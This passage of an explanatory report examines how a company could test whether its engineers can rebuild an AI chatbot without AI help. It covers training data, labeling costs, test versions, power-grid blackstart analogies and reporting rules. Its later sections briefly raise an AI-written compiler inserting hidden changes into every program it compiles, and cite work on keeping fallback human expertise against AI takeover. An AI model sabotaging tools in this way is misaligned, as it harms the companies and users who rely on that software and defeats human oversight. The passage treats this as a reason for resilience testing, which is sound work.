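6. A rewrites some of the best pages as questions and answers.
7. The team trains B from scratch on the newly filtered and rewritten text.
8. B attempts math and coding problems, which ordinary programs check, and open-ended requests, which the grader scores.

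Suppose 200 of every 1,000 pages are worth keeping. The filter from step 2 keeps 140 of them along with 80 bad pages, so 64% of B's text would be good if the team stopped there. If A's filter keeps 180 good pages and 24 bad ones, the share rises to 88%. B could then do the same for a third model.

Unlike a correct compiler, A will make mistakes and may pass them on. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that a DCLM-style filter tended to reject news articles, probably because its examples of good text were mostly questions and answers. If A's filter had the same fault, B would be trained on little news and might score it even lower. The FineWeb researchers treated Llama's scores as the correct answers when they tested their small model, so the test couldn't have exposed faults in those scores. A rebuild team should have people rate a fresh random sample at every stage and compare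 their ratings with the model's.

Another danger is "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on other models' output produce less and less varied text. SYNTH's developers tried to avoid it by basing each question on a real passage, and a rebuild team could do the same in step 6.

A model doesn't have to be very strong to be useful. *It's All Training* cites earlier research in which using rephrasing models larger than about 3 billion weights brought diminishing returns. Olmo 3 offers a partial precedent for using one's own earlier model. To write its exercises about long documents, Ettinger and colleagues tried several open and closed models and settled on their own OLMo 2. OLMo 2 wouldn't satisfy the rebuilt-model rule, though, because its preference training had relied on an OpenAI model as a judge.

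### What the human labels would cost

The best-known figures for human labeling come from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that Long Ouyang and colleagues described in "Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do the labeling. The researchers trained the model on good answers to about 13,000 requests, and trained its grader on rankings of four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests.

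A rebuild team could use the same amounts and also have people rate as many web pages as Llama scored for FineWeb-Edu. The times per item below are assumptions.

| Work | Items | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating web pages | 460,000 | 1 | 7,667 |
| Writing answers | 13,000 | 15 | 3,250 |
| Ranking sets of answers | 33,000 | 15 | 8,250 |
| Total | | | 19,167 |

Forty people working full time would need about 12 weeks, and at $30 an hour their work would cost $575,000. Computing would be much cheaper. At the speed Ettinger and colleagues report for their smaller model, training on a trillion tokens takes about 36,000 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, or $72,000 at the $2 an hour they assume. The team could also avoid rating web pages by using popular forum answers as examples of good text, since the forum's readers have already voted on them.

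Researchers now use far less human labeling for such filters. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) had people label only 50 texts, then used those and 50 machine-scored texts to choose the model that would label everything else. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used a Llama model to score 500,000 documents for a German filter.

People could still supply enough preference pairs for a current recipe. Ranking K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings each covered four to nine answers, so they contained at least 198,000 pairs. That is about as many as Olmo 3's reasoning version used, though InstructGPT's pairs covered fewer requests.

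Writing Olmo 3's 2.3 million worked examples by hand would take about 1,260 working years even at one hour each, and some of the reasoning runs to thousands of words. The team would have to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which the model finds its own solutions and a program checks them. Ettinger and colleagues trained one version of Olmo 3 this way, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. However, its base model had already been trained on AI-written reasoning, so that version doesn't show how well the method would work with a base model trained only on human text.

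Human labels are also harder to trust than they were in 2022. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of crowd workers on a summarizing task had used a language model. Labelers in a rebuild would need the same controls as the engineers, or the seed would contain AI-written text.

### If the rebuilt model is weaker

A team that can't use a strong teacher will probably end up with a weaker model. In a trial for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), adding synthetic questions and answers to the later part of training raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8 to 41.9. The choice of teacher can matter too. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model scored 77.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while a Qwen model of similar size scored 85.4. Ettinger and colleagues think Qwen models do better on knowledge tests mainly because they were distilled from Qwen's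 largest model.

But a strong teacher doesn't always help. When Ettinger and colleagues trained an early version of Olmo 3 further on the large Qwen model's answers, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they paired the same answers with much worse ones and trained the model to prefer the better of each pair, the average rose to 72.9. A rebuild team might get some of this benefit by pairing answers from its own large and small models, but in that experiment the better answers came from a model stronger than the one being trained.

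A weaker result therefore doesn't necessarily show a lack of skill. To find out, the organizers could rerun the team's recipe with the forbidden teacher after the test is over. Suppose the original model scores 80 on a benchmark, the team's model scores 60, and the rerun scores 77. Then the missing teacher accounts for 17 of the 20 points, and the team's own choices can account for at most about three. The talkie developers trained a second model on modern text, with the same design and amount of computing, which makes a similar comparison possible.

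The rerun may be slightly unfair to the team, because a recipe designed around a weak teacher may not suit a strong one. To avoid license restrictions, Ettinger and colleagues used different models to recreate three datasets that other researchers had made with Llama models, and the results were mixed. In short trials, one of their two math datasets raised scores on a benchmark by 18.5 points, against 16.0 for the original, though it also contained more text. The other did about as well as its original. Their Python dataset raised scores on a coding benchmark by only 5.0 points, against 10.3 for the original.

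If customers need abilities that the old model had and the rebuilt one lacks, the company can't claim to have recovered its service, whatever the reason for the weakness. It can prepare by storing the weights of a capable model from an unrelated developer. It could also pay for the human labels in advance, so that an emergency rebuild wouldn't start with 12 weeks of labeling.

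## What each version can show, worked through on one case

Suppose a company runs a small chatbot and wants to know whether its engineers could rebuild it without AI help. A real project, nanochat, gives an idea of the chatbot's size. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote it as a complete teaching example, from training a model to serving it on a web page. *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025) lists 8,304 lines of code in 44 files, plus a 2,004-line file that fixes the versions of the outside packages the code needs. By early 2026, Karpathy could train a model about as capable as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 in three hours on eight H100 chips for about $72.

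At the imaginary company, AI agents wrote the training code, the serving code and the design documents. The driver, compiler and numerical library are recent releases from other organizations, and each contains some AI-written code. A team of four has to write new training and serving code. The team passes if its model beats GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, the benchmark nanochat uses, and people can chat with the model on a web page.

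Such a small target limits what any result can show. METR (2026), which classified contributions to a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible, warns that training at that size probably differs greatly from training a model with more than 100 billion weights. A team that passes has shown it can build a small system, but it may still be unable to rebuild a leading laboratory's model.

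### What the team may use at each layer

The team works on A100 chips from 2020. Karpathy reports that nanochat runs a little more slowly on them, and software from before June 2021 supports them, so the company can use the same hardware for every version of the test.

| Layer | In the example | Strict | Tool-permitted | Documentation-permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | A100, with a possibly machine-designed layout | Allowed as a listed exception | Allowed | Allowed as a listed exception |
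| Driver, compiler and numerical library | Recent, partly AI-written | Copies from before June 2021 only | Allowed | Copies from before June 2021 only |
| Old training and serving code | AI-written | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Chip maker's manual | Human-written | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reference pages for the recent library | AI-written | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Design documents for the chatbot | AI-written | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
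| Training text | Web pages from before June 2021 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The strict and documentation-permitted versions have the same rules for tools, because the recursive exclusion rule applies to software in both. The old training and serving code is off-limits in every version because it is what the teams are trying to rebuild. The rules for model ingredients are a separate choice. The company gives every team the same old web text and has each team select pages with handwritten rules, so differences between the versions can't come from the data.

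In the tool-permitted version, the team can install the recent library but can't read its reference pages. In the documentation-permitted version, it can read those pages, but they may be wrong for the older library it has to use. Engineers had reference pages long before AI, so a company that wants to test skill could reasonably allow them as a named exception in the tool-permitted version.

For questions about nanochat's code, Karpathy recommends the project's discussion pages or DeepWiki, an AI service that a newcomer might take for a manual. All the versions forbid DeepWiki because it is live AI help.

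### What a pass or a failure implies

A team that passes with fewer aids would also pass the same task in the same time with more, because it could ignore the extra ones. So failing with more aids means the team would also fail with fewer.

| Version run | A pass implies a pass in | A failure implies a failure in |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | All the others | No other version |
| Tool-permitted | Both permitted | Strict |
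| Documentation-permitted | Both permitted | Strict |
| Both permitted | No other version | All the others |

Neither the tool-permitted version nor the documentation-permitted version is stricter than the other, because each allows something the other forbids. A team of compiler experts might manage with old tools and good documents, while a team that has only used modern libraries might need the tools more. Running all four versions could produce 16 patterns of passes and failures, but only six are consistent with the implications between versions. If a team passes the strict version and fails the tool-permitted one, for example, something other than access to the tools must have affected the result.

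Misleading documents are one possible cause. Suppose an AI-written design document wrongly states that the checkpoint loader needn't restore the running averages. A team without the document might work out that the loader must restore them, while a team that trusts the document leaves them out and spends weeks looking for the fault. The second team could have ignored the document but had no way to know that it should. METR's first experiment also suggests that people don't reliably put aside an aid that slows them down. A faulty AI-written compiler can break the implications in the same way.

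They also fail when the task changes between versions. If the strict team had used old chips and the other teams new ones, passing would show only that the strict team could build a 2021 system. Its engineers might still not know how to use current tools. Using A100s in every version removes only part of this problem, since the software still differs.

A team can also pass the strict version and fail the tool-permitted one by chance. Suppose it has a 70% chance of passing the strict version and an 80% chance of passing the tool-permitted one. If it tries each once and the results are independent, the chance of that outcome is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, or about one in seven. The implications are about how likely a team is to pass, so one such pair of results doesn't refute them.

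### Running all four combinations

A single run can't show which aid the engineers depend on. Suppose the company runs all four combinations and records how many weeks each takes. These figures are invented.

| | No AI-made documents | AI-made documents |
|---|---|---|
| No AI-made tools | 40 weeks | 30 weeks |
| AI-made tools | 18 weeks | 10 weeks |

AI-made tools save 22 weeks when the team has no AI-made documents (40 − 18) and 20 weeks when it has them (30 − 10). The documents save 10 weeks without the tools (40 − 30) and 8 with them (18 − 10). Together, the tools and documents save 30 weeks, 2 fewer than 22 + 10, so they must overlap a little. For instance, a recent library might prevent a memory problem that the design documents also explain how to avoid.

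In percentages, the tools and documents seem to strengthen each other instead. The documents cut the time by 25% without the tools and by 44% with them. Both calculations are correct, but a company planning for an emergency should use weeks because it has a deadline.

The organizers would have missed most of this if they had recorded only whether the team met a deadline. With a limit of 20 weeks, the team passes with AI-made tools and fails without them, whether or not it has the documents. With 35 weeks, it fails only the strict version. With 15, it passes only when it has both the tools and the documents. It is therefore worth letting a team continue past the deadline and recording when it finishes.

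The 22 weeks also don't measure how much AI contributed to the tools, because the cut-off date excludes everything people have written since June 2021 too. If human-written improvements account for 12 of those weeks, AI-written code accounts for only 10. To separate the two, the company would need a recent toolchain that people had made without AI, and it may not be able to find one.

One team can't do all four runs from a fresh start. Suppose it does the strict run first, and practice cuts its tool-permitted run from 18 weeks to 10. The tools will then seem to have saved 30 weeks rather than 22.

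Four separate teams avoid this problem but may differ in ability. If an average team would have needed 24 weeks with the tools, but the company happened to assign an unusually good one that needed 18, the true saving is 16 weeks. Assigning engineers at random and using several teams for each combination would reduce the effect of such chance differences, but even one set of four runs takes 98 team-weeks.

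A cheaper test could use parts of the system that are about equally difficult, perhaps the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces), the data loader and the checkpoint loader. Each team would build some parts with AI-made tools and others without them, in an order that varies between teams. But some teams should have the documents throughout and others should never see them, because engineers can't forget a design they have read about.

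### Matching the versions to the claims

The company still has to decide which result it needs. Finishing in 40 weeks under the strict rules is harder than finishing in 10 with every aid, but it isn't better evidence for every claim.

| Claim | Best version | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill: the engineers can write training and serving code | Tool-permitted, plus reference pages | They can do so with current tools | They couldn't do so in the time allowed, if the tools worked |
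| Skill: they can also write the toolchain | Strict, with the toolchain in the target | They can do both | Little about AI, since few teams could do this before |
| Origin: nothing in the system came from AI | Strict | The rebuilt system meets the claim, if the records are right | Nothing about where the old system came from |
| Recovery from an outage | Both permitted | They could restore the system in the time they took | They couldn't do so under any version |
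| Recovery after distrust of AI-made software | Documentation-permitted | They could replace the software if they can check the documents | They need more time, better documents or more skill |
| Recovery after distrust of all AI output | Strict | They could start again from older material | They couldn't do so in the time allowed |

The origin claim is unusual because people can often test it without a rebuild. If the company finds one AI-written function in its current system, the claim is false for that system, however skilled the company's engineers are. A strict rebuild would produce a different system for which the claim might be true.

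The skill claim applies only to the people tested. If all four engineers leave the next month, the company no longer has evidence of its staff's skill, although it still has the code they wrote. The company needs both the code and people who can use it to support the recovery claim.

### What power plants can start without

The electricity industry also has to plan for losing something it normally depends on. Most power plants need electricity from the grid to start, because it runs their pumps, fans and controls (U.S. Department of Energy, 2019). In a widespread blackout that supply is gone, so some plants have to be able to start without it.

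NERC oversees the reliability of North America's grid, and its *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) gives the industry's definition of a blackstart unit. It is a generator that can start without support from the grid or stay running when disconnected from it. It must also be able to energize part of the network and meet the needs of the local restoration plan, which must include it.

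This definition follows from its purpose. When the grid fails, the generator no longer needs the factory that made it or the building where its operators trained, so it doesn't matter whether they used grid electricity. Similarly, for recovery from an AI outage, a rebuild is independent if it uses nothing that the outage takes away. It can use an AI-written compiler on a local disk, but not a build tool that calls a hosted model.

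NERC's glossary has a separate entry for a "blackstart capable" unit, which can start on its own but hasn't been contracted for the job. An engineer who could rebuild the chatbot but has no part in the company's emergency plan is in a similar position. The company knows the engineer has the skill but can't count on them being available.

A generator can also depend on the grid indirectly. Some natural gas pipeline compressors need electric power, so a blackout could cut off a gas-fired blackstart unit's fuel. Of the 79 organizations that answered NERC's survey, 42% had no firm contracts for fuel supply or transport. About half of the units surveyed could use a second fuel, but only a few of their operators had tested starting on it. At least one unit had to start on gas before it could switch to its backup fuel. Most operators hadn't looked into whether their backup supplier could deliver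 in a blackout.

More than 150 blackstart units, which exist to restart the grid after a blackout, had outages during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. Most ran on natural gas. The storm didn't black out the whole grid, so NERC still doesn't know how the units would have performed if it had.

A rebuild team might have similar hidden dependencies. Its compiler could be on a local disk but check a license over the internet, or its package server could need a login system that an AI agent maintains. The organizers should disconnect these services during a recovery test. NERC's *EOP-005-2*, an older version of the industry's standard, required grid operators to have each blackstart unit tested in isolation from the grid at least once every three calendar years. Three years between tests is too long for a company whose code and staff change every few months.

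The generator comparison doesn't work for an emergency in which a company distrusts its models' past work. A generator produces the same electricity whatever powered the factory that built it, but an AI-written compiler can insert a hidden change into every program it compiles. A test for that emergency therefore has to consider where the tools came from.

### Outage, withdrawal and distrust

AI can become unavailable in several ways. *Harness Resilience* (2026) lists changes in a coding agent's behavior, lost access, rate limits, removal from a customer's plan, security incidents and complete unavailability. These events affect existing AI-made tools differently.

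| AI-made item | Service outage | Model withdrawn for good | Distrust of all past AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler on a local disk | Works | Works, but somebody else must repair it | Unusable until people replace or check it |
| Build tool that calls the model | Stops | Stops until people change it | Unusable |
| Manual on a local disk | Readable | Readable, but somebody else must update it | At best a list of claims to check |
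| Chatbot's saved weights | Usable | Usable | Suspect |

The company wouldn't rebuild anything during an outage that lasts an afternoon, because the invented team needs 10 weeks even with both kinds of aid. It would make more sense to restore a backup or wait. A rebuild becomes relevant only if the backup is missing or the company can't trust it.

If a supplier permanently withdraws a model, the tools will work on the first day, but the company will eventually have to repair and update them. It can use another supplier's model to help, if one is available. NERC's definition would allow something similar, since it includes a generator that stays running on its own. A company could reasonably include a spare model in its emergency plan, but an exercise that used one would test the model as well as the staff. It wouldn't be a rebuild test, because a rebuild test forbids live AI help.

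If no other model is available, people have to do the maintenance. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that removing an AI system doesn't bring back the human ability it displaced, because skilled staff may have left and the rest may have lost confidence in their own judgment. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that companies which replace people with AI may keep up their output while losing the ability to recover. Neither shows how common this loss of ability is among AI developers, but both are reasons to test more than the first day. A test for a withdrawn model could run with both aids for several months, and the organizers could introduce a compiler bug and a driver update that makes the manual wrong during that time.

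An emergency in which the team distrusts all past AI output is much more demanding. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* advises companies to set separate goals for restoring a service and restoring trust in it: "A system brought back online before its behavior is validated is not recovered." By that standard, a company that restores its chatbot with suspect tools has ended the outage but hasn't recovered. The strict version fits this emergency and would take the invented team 40 weeks.

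If the company distrusts only one model and has good records of which model wrote what, it can keep everything that other models wrote. The rebuild might then take closer to 10 weeks than 40. The company could estimate the difference in advance by counting how many of its tools each model wrote.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that when people hand important work to AI, what matters is whether they can take it back in practice. It recommends independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested procedures for switching over. A recovery test can provide evidence of the expertise and the procedures, but only for the kind of loss it simulates.

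### Whether "unassisted" means anything by itself

The differences between these claims suggest that the meaning of "unassisted" depends on the claim. Karpathy's description of nanochat is a useful test. When he released it in October 2025, he called it "basically entirely hand-written (with tab autocomplete)", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Even the Inventor of Vibe Coding Says Vibe Coding Can't Cut It*. He had tried coding agents a few times and found them unhelpful.

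"Unassisted" is close to the truth for the claim that Karpathy can write such a system himself, provided the autocomplete only finished lines he had already planned. The claim that AI wrote none of the code depends on what the autocomplete supplied, since a language model's suggestion is AI-written code but a completed variable name isn't. How he typed the code has little bearing on whether somebody could restore nanochat in an outage.

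Every version of the test forbids live AI help, but this shared rule doesn't give the word a core meaning. An engineer who asks a chatbot to explain a method and then writes the code alone has broken the rules of a rebuild test, even though the code is human-made by the standard used here. The ban on live help is mainly meant to test skill and recovery.

A community can also give "unassisted" a default meaning, as Antarctic Logistics and Expeditions did for polar journeys. People who know the definition can then understand the word even if nobody states a claim. But they still can't tell whether a traveler found the way alone, so they need a stated claim to know what a success proves.

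Even the strict version allows some AI assistance. Engineers can use what they learned from a chatbot last year, and organizers may make exceptions for search ranking and narrow optimizers. Some people would still reserve the word "unassisted" for this version. They could argue that an AI-written library is assistance, and that a company that uses one while calling its team unassisted is taking credit for a model's work. They are right about the origin claim, but if any assistance at all disqualifies a team, teams that follow the strict version aren't unassisted either.

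Polar travelers have argued about such labels for longer and have made similar compromises. PECS's *Definitions and Guidelines* (2020) lets travelers who make frequent satellite calls for advice keep the "unsupported" label, but describes the calls as a sign of dependence. A rebuild report could likewise keep the label and describe how heavily the team relied on permitted tools.

The strict version can also mislead a company about what its engineers can do. If the invented team has 20 weeks, it fails the strict version and passes the tool-permitted one. A manager who accepts only the strict result would wrongly conclude that the engineers can't write training code.

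Other people would drop the word, as the polar community largely has. Expeditions had begun adding it to "unsupported" just because it sounded good, according to Explorersweb's *Media, Adventurers Continue to Misrepresent Polar Expeditions*. The guide Eric Philips said it gave projects "some confusingly mysterious gravitas". Its meaning had also changed. *His tale of crossing Antarctica was riveting. But how much was fiction?* (Teasdale, 2020) recounts that other polar travelers in 1997 saw Børge Ousland's small sail as an elegant innovation, and that the idea of counting wind as assistance came years later.

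These are good reasons not to use "unassisted" alone in a headline. But the polar community replaced it with more exact labels and kept "unsupported", for which PECS publishes a list of forbidden aids. Without a similar list, any replacement for "unassisted" in rebuild tests would soon be just as vague. Organizers can keep the word as shorthand if they always state the version and the claim with it, as in "unassisted under the tool-permitted rules, as a test of skill at writing training code". Anyone who dislikes the word can drop it from that phrase without losing information.

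### What a test report must declare

PECS uses a short label for each journey and a longer description for details that don't fit in the label. A rebuild report could do the same. For the invented tool-permitted run, the description might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | These engineers can write training and serving code |
| Target and pass mark | All training and serving code; CORE score above 0.2565; working chat page |
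| Rules | Tool-permitted version, with the date of the rules |
| Exceptions | Reference pages, ranked web search, narrow optimizers |
| Tools | Every package and its version, with the name of a person who can explain each important one |
| Training data | Web text from before June 2021, with no model ingredients |
| People | Four engineers chosen by lot from 30; two others refused; nobody dropped out |
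| Time | 18 weeks, with no break from AI beforehand |
| Breaches | One AI search summary in week 9; the team rebuilt that component |
| Result | Passed |

The number who refused matters because volunteers may be more capable than the rest of the staff. The date of the rules matters because later readers may count different things as help, as happened with Ousland's sail. For the tools, nanochat's contribution policy is a useful model. Karpathy asks people to declare any parts to which a language model contributed substantially and that they haven't written or don't fully understand. An organizer who uses this wording finds out whether people understand the tools as well as who wrote them.

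If the team fails, the report should say where the team stopped and why. "Failed after 20 weeks" could mean that nobody knew how to write the data loader, or that a compiler bug took up the last six weeks. The report should also give the time limit and any estimate of how much longer the team would have needed.

The organizers need evidence that other people can check. When somebody disputes a polar claim, PECS asks for route data, photographs, a copy of the written log and witness statements. A rebuild team could keep its Git history, screen recordings and network logs, and an outside observer could confirm which tools the team had installed.

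PECS also requires travelers to change a label that no longer fits their journey. If the network logs show that a build tool had been calling a hosted model since week 3, the team hasn't yet passed any version of the test, even if its chatbot works. The organizers should withdraw the label until the team has removed the tool and redone the work it affected.
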